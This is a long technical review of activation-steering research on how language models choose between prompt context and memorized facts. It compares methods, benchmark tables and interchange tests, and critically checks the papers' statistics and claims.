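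Zhang and colleagues tested KPI on questions that the models had answered from memory despite the altered passage. KPI averaged 66.8% and SpARE 56.7%, but more than half of the gap came from Gemma on MacNoise, where SpARE had edited poorly chosen layers. They also found that features in neighbouring layers often have similar vectors, and the vector of a key feature from layer 28 worked about as well when they added it to earlier layers. Some of SpARE's many features may therefore be near-copies of one pattern.

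The relevant layers also overlap. SpARE edits layers 13 to 16 of Llama 3 8B, and Minder and colleagues located the choice between context and memory in layers 12 to 16 of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

ActAdd also adds a single vector and barely changed Gemma's answers, but its poor results may come from how it computes the vector. It takes the average difference between two groups of prompts, which includes everything that distinguishes them. If a model answers from memory more often when a fact is well known, the vector will partly represent how well known the fact is. Minder and colleagues avoided this by comparing two versions of the same item and training u on its effect. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) also subtracts averages, but it compares each question with and without a false passage.

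SpARE selects features by mutual information, which measures only correlation, so its selection has the same weakness as ActAdd. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly analyse the input from those that affect the output, and a feature of the first kind can predict the source without influencing it. Zhang and colleagues found that the most effective feature in one of Gemma's layers ranked below several weak ones.

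The two findings are therefore compatible, and SpARE probably makes much of the same change less precisely. One direction may not capture the whole change, since the fine-tuned Llama lost 12 points of pair accuracy when a set value replaced the instruction, and KPI's eight features worked better together than any one did alone. A direct test would be to remove the component along u from SpARE's edit and see whether the edit still works. Neither Minder and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues ran this test. Even a positive result would show only what can steer the model, since an unedited model might choose its source by other means.

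### Requirements and costs

Both methods need access to the model's internal activations, which most commercial services don't provide. Someone must also decide in advance whether the model should follow the context or its memory. The one-dimensional control also needs paired prompts with both answers known, and Minder and colleagues first had to fine-tune a model to follow the instructions reliably. They could then use u in other models of the same family, and the edit adds almost no computation.

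SpARE needs no fine-tuning, and about 128 sorted examples are enough for good control. Its main drawback is that it needs an autoencoder for each edited layer. Zhao and colleagues had to train their own for Llama 2 7B, which took about 300 hours per layer on an A100 graphics processor, or 1,200 hours for the four layers they edited. Public autoencoders remove the need for this training, but Zhang and colleagues found no suitable sets for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

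Every passage in Minder and colleagues' tests contradicts the model's memory, so we don't know how much their control worsens performance on other prompts, including those with irrelevant context.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much SpARE hurts performance on questions without a knowledge conflict. They chose questions that the models had answered in line with the passage, so the unsteered models scored at least 99%. The table shows the scores after steering toward the context.

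| Model | NQ-Swap, SpARE | NQ-Swap, KPI | MacNoise, SpARE | MacNoise, KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2 | 95.0 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 | 98.0 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.8 | 99.2 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

SpARE lost between 4 and 23 points on questions where the context and the model's memory supported the same answer, while KPI lost at most 5. Much of SpARE's loss was therefore avoidable, which fits the idea that many of its features contribute little to the choice between context and memory.

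Zhang and colleagues also found that the effective features in Gemma made most attention heads in a later layer attend more to the answer's words in the passage. That helps a model find and copy an answer that is there, but it would not by itself help with the river question, whose answer is not in the prompt.

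## A steering direction learned from false facts and tested on other tasks

Minder et al. and Zhao et al. learned their edits from passages that contradict facts a model has memorized, and tested them mostly on similar passages. An edit that makes a model use its context in general should also help when no memorized fact competes with the prompt, such as when the model has to find a remark in a long conversation. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu et al.) tests a single steering vector on tasks of this second kind.

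### Making the vector

The vector comes from pairs of prompts. One prompt contains only a question, such as "What is the capital of France?" The other puts a false statement or passage before the question, such as "The capital of France is Lyon." Lou and colleagues kept a question if the model answered it correctly on its own, in the original wording and in four paraphrases, but falsely after reading the false text.

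They averaged the residual stream at the last token for each kind of prompt and compared the two averages, layer by layer, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. The researchers chose the layer with the lowest similarity, excluding the last layer, where the difference may only reflect the answer the model is about to give. This was layer 10 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 in Qwen3 8B.

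Zhang and Lin (2026) found in *Simulated Adoption* that when a model goes along with a false context, the context adds a vector nearly perpendicular to the direction of the true answer. This turns the residual stream away from the true answer without shrinking its component in that direction, which is one reason to look at angles. But a wide angle doesn't show why two averages differ. Here, they may differ partly because only one set of prompts includes a passage.

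At the chosen layer, the steering vector and the edit are

v = average without the passage − average with the passage

new h = h + α × v

The edit applies only at the last token of the prompt. Since v points from prompts with a passage to prompts without one, a negative α steers the model toward the context and a positive α steers it toward memory.

The edit closely resembles context-aware decoding. For a prompt whose h equals the average with the passage, setting α to −1 gives 2 × (average with) − (average without), which is the same formula with activations in place of logits. Setting α to 1 would make h equal the average without a passage. The averages come from many earlier questions, so the method doesn't need a second run for each new question.

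### Comparison on NQ-Swap

Lou and colleagues count a reply as following the context if it contains the passage's answer but not the memorized one. Replies with both answers count for neither source. The table gives the percentage of NQ-Swap replies that followed the context when each method steered the model toward it.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
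| No steering | 49.4 | 36.7 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
| PH3 | 52.4 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 49.1 |
| JuICE | 54.5 | 48.4 | 66.9 | 58.3 |
| One-dimensional control | 52.3 | 46.1 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| SpARE | 52.7 | 54.4 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.4 | 55.2 | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| CSKS | 57.2 | 49.7 | 62.9 | 56.8 |
| ContextFocus | 56.8 | 42.3 | 58.1 | 51.2 |
| Lou and colleagues | 55.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 | 60.2 |

*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CSKS, and ContextFocus is another form of activation steering. Both did better than the new vector on Llama, although the original table prints 55.5 in bold as the best result. The table also swaps two citations. PH3 is by Jin and colleagues, and JuICE is by Li, Chen and Tong. The scores are probably in the right rows, since JuICE also beat PH3 in Li, Chen and Tong's own tests.

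The test set is 15% of NQ-Swap, or at most about 600 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Most of the differences in the Llama column could therefore be noise. The location of the edit matters about as much as the choice of method. Editing the same layer before its MLP instead of after it raised Llama to 59.7% and Mistral to 71.1%, but left Gemma at 53.2%, barely above its unsteered score.

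Shifts toward memory were larger in every model except Qwen. Memorized answers rose from 33.7% to 56.8% in Llama and from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, had found it harder to steer models toward memory. The results may differ because Lou and colleagues test only questions that the model can answer without the passage, so there is always a memorized answer to recover.

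The comparison lacks a plain instruction to use the passage. In Li, Chen and Tong's tests, an instruction alone raised Llama 3 8B from 18.5% to 33.4% on NQ-Swap, within 2 points of JuICE. Adding evidence to the prompt also had a larger effect than adding the vector. When Lou and colleagues increased the context strength from 1 to 8 (apparently the number of supporting passages), the share of unsteered Llama's answers that followed the context rose from 49.4% to 73.5%. Steering added 6 points at the lowest context strength and about 1 at the highest.

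Gains from different studies are hard to compare because the models, prompts, scoring and tuning all differ, and any of these could matter more than the method. SpARE added 35 points for Llama 3 8B in Zhao and colleagues' tests but only 3 for Llama 3.1 8B in this comparison. Zhang and colleagues tested only questions that a model had answered from memory despite the passage, and found that SpARE switched 48.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the passage's. At that rate, SpARE would have gained about 16 points in this comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' test, context-aware decoding switched only 14.7% of answers and examples in the prompt switched 16.0%, although both had done much better in Zhao and colleagues' study.

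### Other conflicts and other tasks

Lou and colleagues applied the NQ-Swap vector to other datasets without refitting it. With Llama, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 27.0% to 34.1% on MacNoise and from 30.0% to 53.3% on MemoTrap, but only from 60.0% to 60.7% on CounterFact. They also learned a vector from single false sentences in Li, Chen and Tong's dataset and found that it worked on the longer false paragraphs. The effects of individual attention heads had reversed between these two formats, so the vector must depend less on prompt format than those heads do.

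The remaining tests are less like NQ-Swap. RGB supplies documents with planted errors, and CRAG supplies web pages that may be outdated or irrelevant. LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval contain questions about earlier conversations. IFEval and FollowBench measure whether a reply follows instructions, such as those about length and format. Each test is scored on its own scale, before and after steering toward the context.

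| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 |
| LoCoMo | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 |
| IFEval | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 |
| FollowBench | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 |

Every score went up, but most of the gains are small. Llama's gain on IFEval is 7 of 500 prompts, about the size of the reported margins of error. (An appendix gives the gain as 3.0 points, which doesn't match the scores.) The most surprising result is Qwen's 17-point gain on LoCoMo-Plus, where the model has to connect a new message with something said earlier. In one example, an earlier remark about identity theft explains why someone now shreds receipts. No memorized fact conflicts with that remark, so a preference for context over memory can't fully explain the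 gain.

The paper's example cases list positive values of α, from 0.5 to 2, for edits that made a model follow its prompt, although positive values should favour memory. Anyone reproducing these results or reusing the vector would have to check the sign first.

### A preference between sources, or attention to the prompt?

Lou and colleagues argue that the vector captures a choice between competing sources, but it might capture something simpler, such as whether the prompt contains a passage. To test this, they made two more vectors in the same way, replacing the false passage with one that supports the memorized answer or one from an unrelated question. The table shows Llama's context answers after steering with each vector.

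| Test | No steering | Irrelevant passage | Agreeing passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 81.7 | 83.2 | 84.4 | 96.5 |
| MacNoise | 27.4 | 34.0 | 31.2 | 44.5 |
| MemoTrap | 29.7 | 47.5 | 49.9 | 57.0 |
| CounterFact | 60.8 | 55.1 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

The best support for a specific preference comes from ParaConflict, a dataset by Li, Chen and Tong. The vector from false passages added 15 points there, while the vector from irrelevant passages added less than 2. On CounterFact, the vectors from agreeing and irrelevant passages reduced the number of answers that followed the context. If all three vectors merely made the model read its prompt, they should have had similar effects.

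On MemoTrap, by contrast, the vector from irrelevant passages added 18 points, about two-thirds of the main vector's 27. Those 18 points can't come from a learned preference between two answers, because a passage about another question contains no rival answer. When steering toward memory, the irrelevant-passage vector also produced most of the main vector's effect, with 58 of 71 points on ParaConflict and 13 of 18 on CounterFact.

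Some of the difference between the vectors may also come from their lengths. If irrelevant passages change the residual stream less than false ones do, the resulting vector is shorter, and the same α gives a weaker edit.

The cosine similarity between the main vector and the irrelevant-passage vector is 0.88. This seems to favour the simpler explanation, but it overstates how much prompts with any passage share, because both vectors are differences from the same no-passage average. If the three averages were perpendicular and equally long, the two vectors would still have a cosine of 0.5. The observed value is well above that, so prompts with any passage do share something.

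A cosine of 0.88 is also compatible with a component that is specific to conflict. If the two vectors are equally long, their difference is about half as long as either one. This difference is the average with a false passage minus the average with an irrelevant one, so anything common to all passages cancels out. Steering with it would test for a specific preference better than the controls in the table do.

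For now, the vector most likely combines a general tendency to use the prompt with a smaller part that matters when the prompt contradicts memory. The general tendency fits the gain on LoCoMo-Plus, but the results on ParaConflict and CounterFact are hard to explain without the smaller part. However, successful steering doesn't show how an unedited model chooses between the prompt and memory, as Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) point out in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*

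### What steering costs

When a prompt has no conflicting context, steering toward context can only harm an answer that was already correct. Lou and colleagues applied the same edits to questions that Llama answered correctly. Steering toward the context left 85.5% of the answers correct on ParaConflict, 86.7% on MacNoise, 91.1% on MemoTrap and 91.7% on CounterFact.

Steering toward memory also lowered accuracy, to 80.8% on MacNoise. This is odd if the vector simply strengthens memory, because memory was the only source of the answer. The likely reason is that these prompts already have no passage, so a positive α pushes their activations past the average for such prompts, to values the model rarely produces without steering.

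Another drawback is that Llama gives fewer valid replies under steering, according to an appendix that lists the counts at different strengths. The percentages must be shares of the valid replies only. On ParaConflict, for instance, 98.8% of the original 1,711 replies would be 1,690, but Llama gave only 1,292 valid replies after steering. Multiplying each percentage by its own count of valid replies gives the number of context answers.

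| Test | Valid replies | Context answers (%) | Context answers (number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 1,711 → 1,292 | 81.8 → 98.8 | 1,400 → 1,276 |
| MacNoise | 1,047 → 706 | 27.3 → 43.8 | 286 → 309 |
| MemoTrap | 624 → 571 | 30.1 → 58.0 | 188 → 331 |
| CounterFact | 2,160 → 2,005 | 60.8 → 63.0 | 1,313 → 1,263 |

If steering caused the missing replies, it reduced the number of context answers on two of the four tests, and the large percentage gain on MacNoise amounts to 23 answers. Only MemoTrap shows a large gain either way. These percentages are close to those in the table of controls, so the same problem may affect that table. The margin for error is also narrow, since moving α from −1.4 to −1.6 on MacNoise cut the valid replies from 706 to 147. The strengths in the appendix differ between datasets, although the paper describes them as chosen on NQ-Swap alone.

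### Following false documents

Llama's largest gain, from 62% to 82%, is on 100 RGB questions with deliberately false documents. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) created these questions in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* to test whether models detect errors. They used ChatGPT to generate questions it could answer, verified the answers, then replaced the right answers in the supporting documents with wrong ones. The prompt included a warning that documents might contain errors. A model succeeded if it reported the errors and gave the right answer.

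On the English questions, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 89% without documents to 9% with the false ones, and the model reported an error in at most 8% of cases.

Lou and colleagues give credit for the false answer. In one case, steering changed the model's answer for the winner of the 2018 World Cup final from France to Germany, which they counted as a correction. Chen and colleagues' rules would count the same change as an error. If 62% of Llama's replies gave the false answer before steering and 82% did afterwards, at most 38% could have been right before and at most 18% afterwards.

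A higher score is still useful if the user wants the model to take the documents as premises. But it measures how often the model follows its context. To show judgment, the model would have to respond differently to true and false documents. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) proposes a measure for this called situated faithfulness, which averages the model's accuracy with true documents and its accuracy with false ones. The correct answer is the true one in both cases, so a model that always follows its documents scores 50%. Suppose an unsteered model gets 90% right with true documents and 30% with false ones, for a score of 60%. If steering changes these accuracies to 95% and 15%, the model follows its documents more often but its score drops to 55%.

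A fixed α adds the same vector whether the document is true or false. Much like lowering a response criterion, this makes the model accept more of what it reads without making it better at telling which parts are true. CRAG comes closer to testing that ability, because its pages vary in quality and the correct answers are real facts. Llama gained about 2 points on CRAG.

Models sometimes ignore an absurd passage even without steering. Longpre and colleagues replaced numbers in passages with names, so that the stated answer was of the wrong type. A model they had trained on NQ still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. Steering toward the context can make a model follow such a passage. When a passage gave 360 as the number of episodes in season 4 of *The Flash*, unsteered Llama answered 23. At an intermediate steering strength, it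 answered, "The correct answer should be 23, not 360." At the final setting, it answered "360 episodes" without mentioning the error.

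## Whether the unedited model uses the directions that steer it

A steering vector can make a model answer from the context instead of from memory even if the unedited model doesn't use that vector to select between the two. Later layers may respond to a change that never happens without steering.

Suppose the later layers follow the context whenever a + b is above 10, where a and b are the residual stream's values along two directions. In ordinary prompts, a stays close to 4 while b ranges from 2 to 12, so whether the unedited model follows the context depends on b. Adding 10 to a will still make the model follow the context every time, so a's direction will seem to control whether the model uses the context or its memorized facts.

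A value can also predict the model's choice without affecting it, as some sparse-autoencoder features do. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a variable can be read from a model's activations and whether it can be used to steer the model. Showing that the unedited model uses the value requires a further test of whether it varies between ordinary runs and whether changes of that size alter the answer.

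### How large a successful edit can be

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with the changes in activations that occur without steering. They gave Llama ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word to translate. In another version of the prompt, they shuffled the translations so that they no longer matched the English words. The difference between the two prompts' activations at a given layer shows how much the correct examples change the residual stream. They did the same with Qwen, using present and past tenses.

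Steering recovered much of the effect of a good demonstration, but the vectors were 26 times as long as the median natural change in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. Vectors of natural length had almost no effect. Copying activations from the unshuffled prompt at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of copying them at that layer and every later one.

These two cases involve no knowledge conflict, and the researchers chose them because steering worked well there. Edits that change which source the model relies on can be much closer to natural size. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* steered Llama toward the context with α between −1 and −2, which is one to two times the average difference between prompts with and without a false passage. But the prompts already contained a passage, so the edit still pushed most of them beyond the usual values.

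Shih, Winnicki and Darve also found an edit that does change the state a model computes from. They fine-tuned a model to write down a running state while processing a series of moves, then flipped one hidden part of that state in the activations without changing the text. The model's next state followed from the edited one 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. An ordinary steering vector produced the desired next state in 64% of new cases, but at most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that held the state, so the two edits changed mostly different things.

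### The same claim with more or less authority

Shih, Winnicki and Cao looked for evidence that the unedited model uses these directions when it chooses between the prompt and its memory. They kept a false claim fixed and changed only the wording that presented it. A high-authority prompt says "The grass is definitely purple", and its low-authority partner says "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". The model then picks the colour of grass from 12 options. Qwen2.5-7B gave the stated colour on 90% of the high-authority prompts and 14% of the low-authority ones. This 76-point difference is called the authority gap.

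The direction for authority came from prompts in which the claim was true, so context and memory supported the same answer. This keeps the direction from just recording which of the two determines the answer. At each layer, the direction is the average residual stream at the last token for high-authority prompts minus the average for low-authority ones.

They first steered with this difference at a single layer, multiplying it by a strength α. Adding it at α = 4 raised the share of stated answers on low-authority prompts from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it at α = 3 lowered the share on high-authority prompts from 90% to 6%. These edits are three or four times the average natural difference, so they don't show that the unedited model uses the direction.

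Steering can also shift answers when the unedited model barely responds to a prompt's wording. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" moved Qwen's choices by only about 1 point, but directions learned from other signs of authority, such as a credible source or cited evidence, could shift its answers on these prompts.

### Exchanging natural values

Shih and colleagues then replaced these large edits with values that the model itself had produced. Let s be the authority direction scaled to length 1, and let z = s·h be the position of the residual stream h along it. For a matched pair of prompts, the edit to the low-authority one is

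new h = h + (z_high − z_low) × s

If z is 9 in the high-authority run and 2 in the low-authority run, the edit adds 7 units of s to the low-authority run and changes nothing perpendicular to s. The reverse edit subtracts 7 units from the high-authority run. The researchers call this swap interchange. They repeated it at eight layers because swapping at one layer had a smaller effect, and they always took the inserted values from unedited runs.

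They measured the result by gap closure:

gap closure = (rise on low-authority prompts + fall on high-authority prompts) / authority gap

Suppose a model gives the stated answer on 90% of high-authority prompts and 10% of low-authority ones, and the swap changes these figures to 66% and 40%. The gap shrinks from 80 points to 26, so gap closure is (30 + 24)/80, or about 68%.

A perfect swap would reverse the gap between the two kinds of prompt, which counts as a gap closure of 200%. A closure of 68% therefore means that the average swap reproduced only 34% of the effect of authority. The abstract's figures for how much of the shift interchange reproduces, 30–68%, should likewise be halved to 15–34% to give the share of a complete swap's effect.

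| Model | Gap closure (%) | 95% interval | Average share of the effect reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 | 61–75 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 48–64 | 28 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 30 | 25–37 | 15 |

Random directions closed almost none of the gap, but they are easy to beat because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Stricter controls used directions that match how real activations vary. In Qwen, the authority swap had about seven times the effect of the strongest such control. In Llama and OLMo, it had 2.9 and 2.2 times the effect of the best control made from differences between real activations. Another kind of matched control did nearly as well as the authority direction in Llama, with a ratio of only 1.2, and the separation in OLMo was marginal. There is good evidence that unedited Qwen uses the direction for part of its choice, and weaker evidence that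 Llama and OLMo do.

Most of authority's effect still lies outside this direction, so Shih and colleagues added up to three more at each layer. On held-out colour facts, a swap reproduced an average of 33% of the effect with one direction, 69% with two and 84% with four. They then rebuilt the sets of directions after shuffling the authority labels. Shuffled sets of two directions did at least as well as the real set in all 99 attempts, and shuffled sets of four did so in 66 of 99. Random mixes of the added directions also beat the original pair.

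The added directions therefore affect the answer but don't specifically represent authority. They came from prompts with a conflict, where high- and low-authority activations also differ in which answer the model is about to give. Swapping them may largely copy the outcome of the choice from one run to the other. Directions computed with shuffled labels would still capture that difference, which would explain why they worked so well.

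Of the earlier methods, Minder and colleagues' one-dimensional control comes closest to passing this kind of test, because they trained it by swapping natural values between paired prompts. But in training, they searched for whatever direction would flip the answer, while Shih and colleagues computed their first direction from averages before testing its effect.

### From colours to materials, states and countries

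If a model had one general direction for the authority of a claim, a direction learned on colours should also work on other facts. Shih and colleagues tested this in Qwen with questions about what objects are made of. They took the exchanged values from the task being tested and varied only the direction. The table shows gap closure in percent.

| Task tested | Direction learned on that task | Direction learned on the other task |
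|---|---|---|
| Colours | 73.6 | 21.4 |
| Materials | 57.4 | 8.5 |

The 73.6% figure for colour comes from a separate comparison. On materials, the colour direction did only slightly better than the strongest control, a direction unrelated to authority that closed 4.3%. The materials direction, applied to colour, clearly beat its controls but was still much weaker than colour's own direction.

The researchers also kept the material direction and inserted values measured on colour prompts, which closed 68% of the gap. This is limited evidence of transfer because the colour task supplied only one number per layer. Average values for high and low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts, and breaking the link between the values and authority nearly eliminated the effect. The colour values may convey little more than whether the claim sounded certain, and the material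 task had to supply the direction through which they had an effect.

The gap between decoding and control is even wider for state and country facts. A direction learned on one kind of fact almost perfectly distinguished high- from low-authority prompts about the other, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 (the chance that a random high-authority prompt scores above a random low-authority one). But when the researchers swapped values along that direction, the largest effects at any of Qwen's 28 layers were 0.014 and 0.038, compared with natural authority gaps of 0.454 and 0.492.

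The edits covered one layer at a time, so they may have been too weak to reveal a distributed effect. The large result on colours also required repeated swaps. Adding redundant statements, such as ones identifying each entity with itself, reduced the natural gap to 0.120 for countries and 0.065 for states, although authority remained decodable.

### Why one study finds broad transfer and another does not

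Lou and colleagues found that a single vector raised scores on several unrelated tasks. Their study measured something different from this one, so the two sets of results may not conflict, though they appear to.

| | Lou and colleagues | Shih and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between the prompts | presence of a false passage | stated authority of the same claim |
| Edit | add a multiple of one vector at one layer | exchange natural values at eight layers |
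| Measure | answers or task scores | share of the authority gap closed |
| What success shows | the vector can improve scores | natural variation along the direction affects the choice |

Geometry alone could produce much of the difference. Suppose the material prompts differ by 10 units along their own (native) authority direction, and the imported direction has a cosine of 0.4 with it. The prompts then differ by 4 units along the imported direction. An interchange that inserts those 4 units moves the activation by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units along the native direction, or 16% of the natural change. Steering with a 10-unit vector along the imported direction would move it by 4 units, and multiplying that vector by 2.5 would move it by the full 10. The same imported direction could therefore fail under interchange and succeed under steering.

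Lou and colleagues call their vector a useful control axis rather than a complete mechanism. They acknowledge that, except in the test with false documents, a corrected answer doesn't show whether the original error came from memory, failing to find the evidence, reasoning or writing the response. Their results are evidence that one edit helps on many tasks. Testing whether the unedited model uses the same direction on all those tasks would require natural-value swaps on each of them. Conversely, adding the colour direction at several strengths to prompts about materials would show whether it is weak only under interchange.

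### Does a rotated hidden state mean simulated adoption?

Zhang and Lin measured the residual stream without editing it and found that a false context adds a vector nearly perpendicular to the true answer's direction. They gave Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, with added text that presented a wrong answer as a new discovery or as the preferred one. They kept the cases in which the model answered correctly without the added text but switched to the wrong answer with it.

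They considered two ways the context could keep the model from giving the correct answer. It might make the whole residual stream longer, so that the normalization before the unembedding shrinks the part supporting the correct answer. Or it might add a vector in another direction, rotating the residual stream away from that answer.

| Model | Length without the claim / length with it | Cosine of the added vector with the correct answer's direction |
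|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.01 | −0.115 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.978 | −0.060 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1.06 | −0.146 |

The lengths barely changed, so Zhang and Lin favour rotation as the general explanation. They conclude that the model bypasses the memorized truth without suppressing it, and only simulates adopting the new claim.

Their measurements don't support the claim that the memorized signal keeps its size. The length that stays stable is that of the whole residual stream vector, most of which has nothing to do with the correct answer. The score for that answer fell sharply in the last fifth of the layers, often from strongly positive to near zero or below. These vectors were not exactly perpendicular to the correct answer's direction, so they could change the component along it.

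Adding a vector nearly perpendicular to the correct answer's direction can still remove most of the signal for that answer. For example, if a residual stream of length 100 has a component of 10 along that direction, adding a vector of length 80 whose cosine with the direction is −0.115, about 7 degrees from perpendicular, changes the component by −9.2 and leaves only 0.8. The total length can still be 100 if the added vector also cancels part of the original stream.

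Zhang and Lin contrast these cosines with −1, which would mean that the context only subtracted the correct answer's vector. Few real changes would do only that, because a false claim also adds a new answer and other information. Zhang and Lin also report that the cosine explains 90% of the variation in the correct answer's loss of score in Qwen and 87% in GLM. But the model computes that score from the product of the residual stream and the answer's vector, so a strong relationship is almost guaranteed. The relationship also suggests that the small negative part of the added vector matters a great deal.

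The analysis leaves out cases in which a model was given the false claim but didn't follow it, so it can't show whether this geometry is specific to following the claim. Zhang and Lin suggest that a small change in the context could make the model switch back to its memorized answer, but they didn't test this.

A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model has not unlearned the fact, but this would also hold if the model fully accepted the claim for the rest of the conversation. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, which used a different kind of task, Jayabahu (2026) could still decode the truth from a model that always answered a rival falsely. However, the prompt had stated that truth, and decoding it does not show that the model believed or used it. The word "simulated" implies that the model keeps treating the old answer as true, which the angle of a vector at the end of one question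 can't establish. Testing which answer the model relies on in later questions would be more informative.

### Is copying easier to induce than recall?

The position in the prompt where an edit works can also help show how the two answers compete. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, steered Gemma 2 2B, T5Gemma 2B and OLMo 2 1B at three positions: the false answer's tokens, the subject's tokens and the last token of the prompt.

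They wrote pairs of sentences containing the same false answer. In one pair, the relevant sentence states that Elkhorn Ridge is on the continent of "Americas" (it is in Antarctica), while the irrelevant one mentions Americas only as a source of seeds for gardeners. Their vector is the average activation for irrelevant sentences minus the average for relevant ones, so a positive α pushes the model toward recall and a negative α toward copying.

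On prompts that directly asserted the false answer, restoring recall took a steering strength of α = 30 and worked only at the false answer's tokens. It also sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. High perplexity can signal garbled output. Inducing copying took only α = −3, worked at all three positions and raised perplexity little. At strengths of 100 in either direction, output quality collapsed.

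The success rates show the opposite pattern. The table gives the highest exact-match score across all layers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with edits at the false answer's tokens.

| Order of the prompt | Behaviour induced | Gemma 2 2B | T5Gemma 2B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | recall, α = 30 | 66 | 74 | 25 |
| Question first | copying, α = −3 | 34 | 46 | 15 |
| Context first | recall, α = 30 | 54 | 70 | 52 |
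| Context first | copying, α = −3 | 3 | 21 | 8 |

Copying is easier in that it needs a weaker edit and can start from more positions. But it did not succeed more often, and it rarely succeeded in Gemma when the context came first. Some of the copying scores for prompts with the question first are uncertain, because the paper's text gives them as the unsteered models' recall scores.

The tenfold difference in strength is also only a rough measure, because Farahani and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100, with nothing between 3 and 30. The system prompt told the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one, which may have made copying easier to trigger. The starting points also differed, since steering toward recall had to overcome a direct assertion, while steering toward copying had to overcome a memorized fact.

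Restoring recall seems to work by disabling the false answer. After the false answer's tokens were edited, attention to them dropped in later layers, attention to the subject rose and the true answer became more likely. Similarly, Jin and colleagues had found that blocking attention to the stated answer made the memorized one more likely. But at α = 30, the edit is 30 times the average difference between the two kinds of sentence. An edit that large may simply prevent later heads from using the word, without using any mechanism by which an unedited model ignores its context. Adding a random vector of the same length to the same tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

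The copying experiments also show that a model can appear to prefer the context when it is only repeating a word from it. Their prompts mention the false answer in a vague sentence that doesn't bear on the question. One template, filled in with Lyon, reads "Official logs include the Lyon entry." If the question is what the capital of France is, the edit counts as successful when the model says "Lyon", although someone who believed the whole prompt would still answer "Paris".

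## Steering judgments of logical validity

A model can't copy its verdict on a syllogism from the premises, so syllogisms are a harder test of steering than most of the earlier ones. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) steered eight small models from 2024 as the models judged whether arguments were valid. Most of the models improved on the paper's measures, but much of the improvement may come from correcting a general leaning toward one verdict rather than from reducing belief bias.

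### The arguments and the vector

Valentino and colleagues generated about 16,000 arguments from 24 logical schemes, using nouns from WordNet, a database that records which categories belong to which others. The arguments cover all four combinations of validity and plausibility. One valid but implausible argument is that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. The model has to judge this argument valid even though it has a false premise as well as a false conclusion.

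Some of the labels are debatable. The paper's example of an invalid, plausible argument concludes that "all edible fruits are fruits". In ordinary English, that conclusion can't be false, so it follows from any premises. The argument is invalid only if "edible fruits" is treated as a single term with no logical connection to "fruits".

The researchers first trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict validity and plausibility from a model's activations after it had read the argument. Both were easiest to read in the later layers, with a peak in the third quarter of the network. They therefore steered in that region, at the last token of the prompt. The vector comes from 2,400 training arguments:

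v = average activation for correct verdicts − average activation for incorrect verdicts

They added α times this vector to the residual stream, with α ranging from −3 to 3. The table gives the results for seven of the models, without worked examples in the prompt. The paper uses its own version of the content effect.

| Model | Best α | Accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.9 | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 |
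| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 77.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.8 | 73.3 → 74.1 | 32.4 → 20.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6 | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.3 | 75.7 → 77.8 | 14.4 → 12.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0 | 85.3 | 7.1 |

The largest gain came from a negative α. This is odd, because subtracting a vector that stood for correctness should make a model worse.

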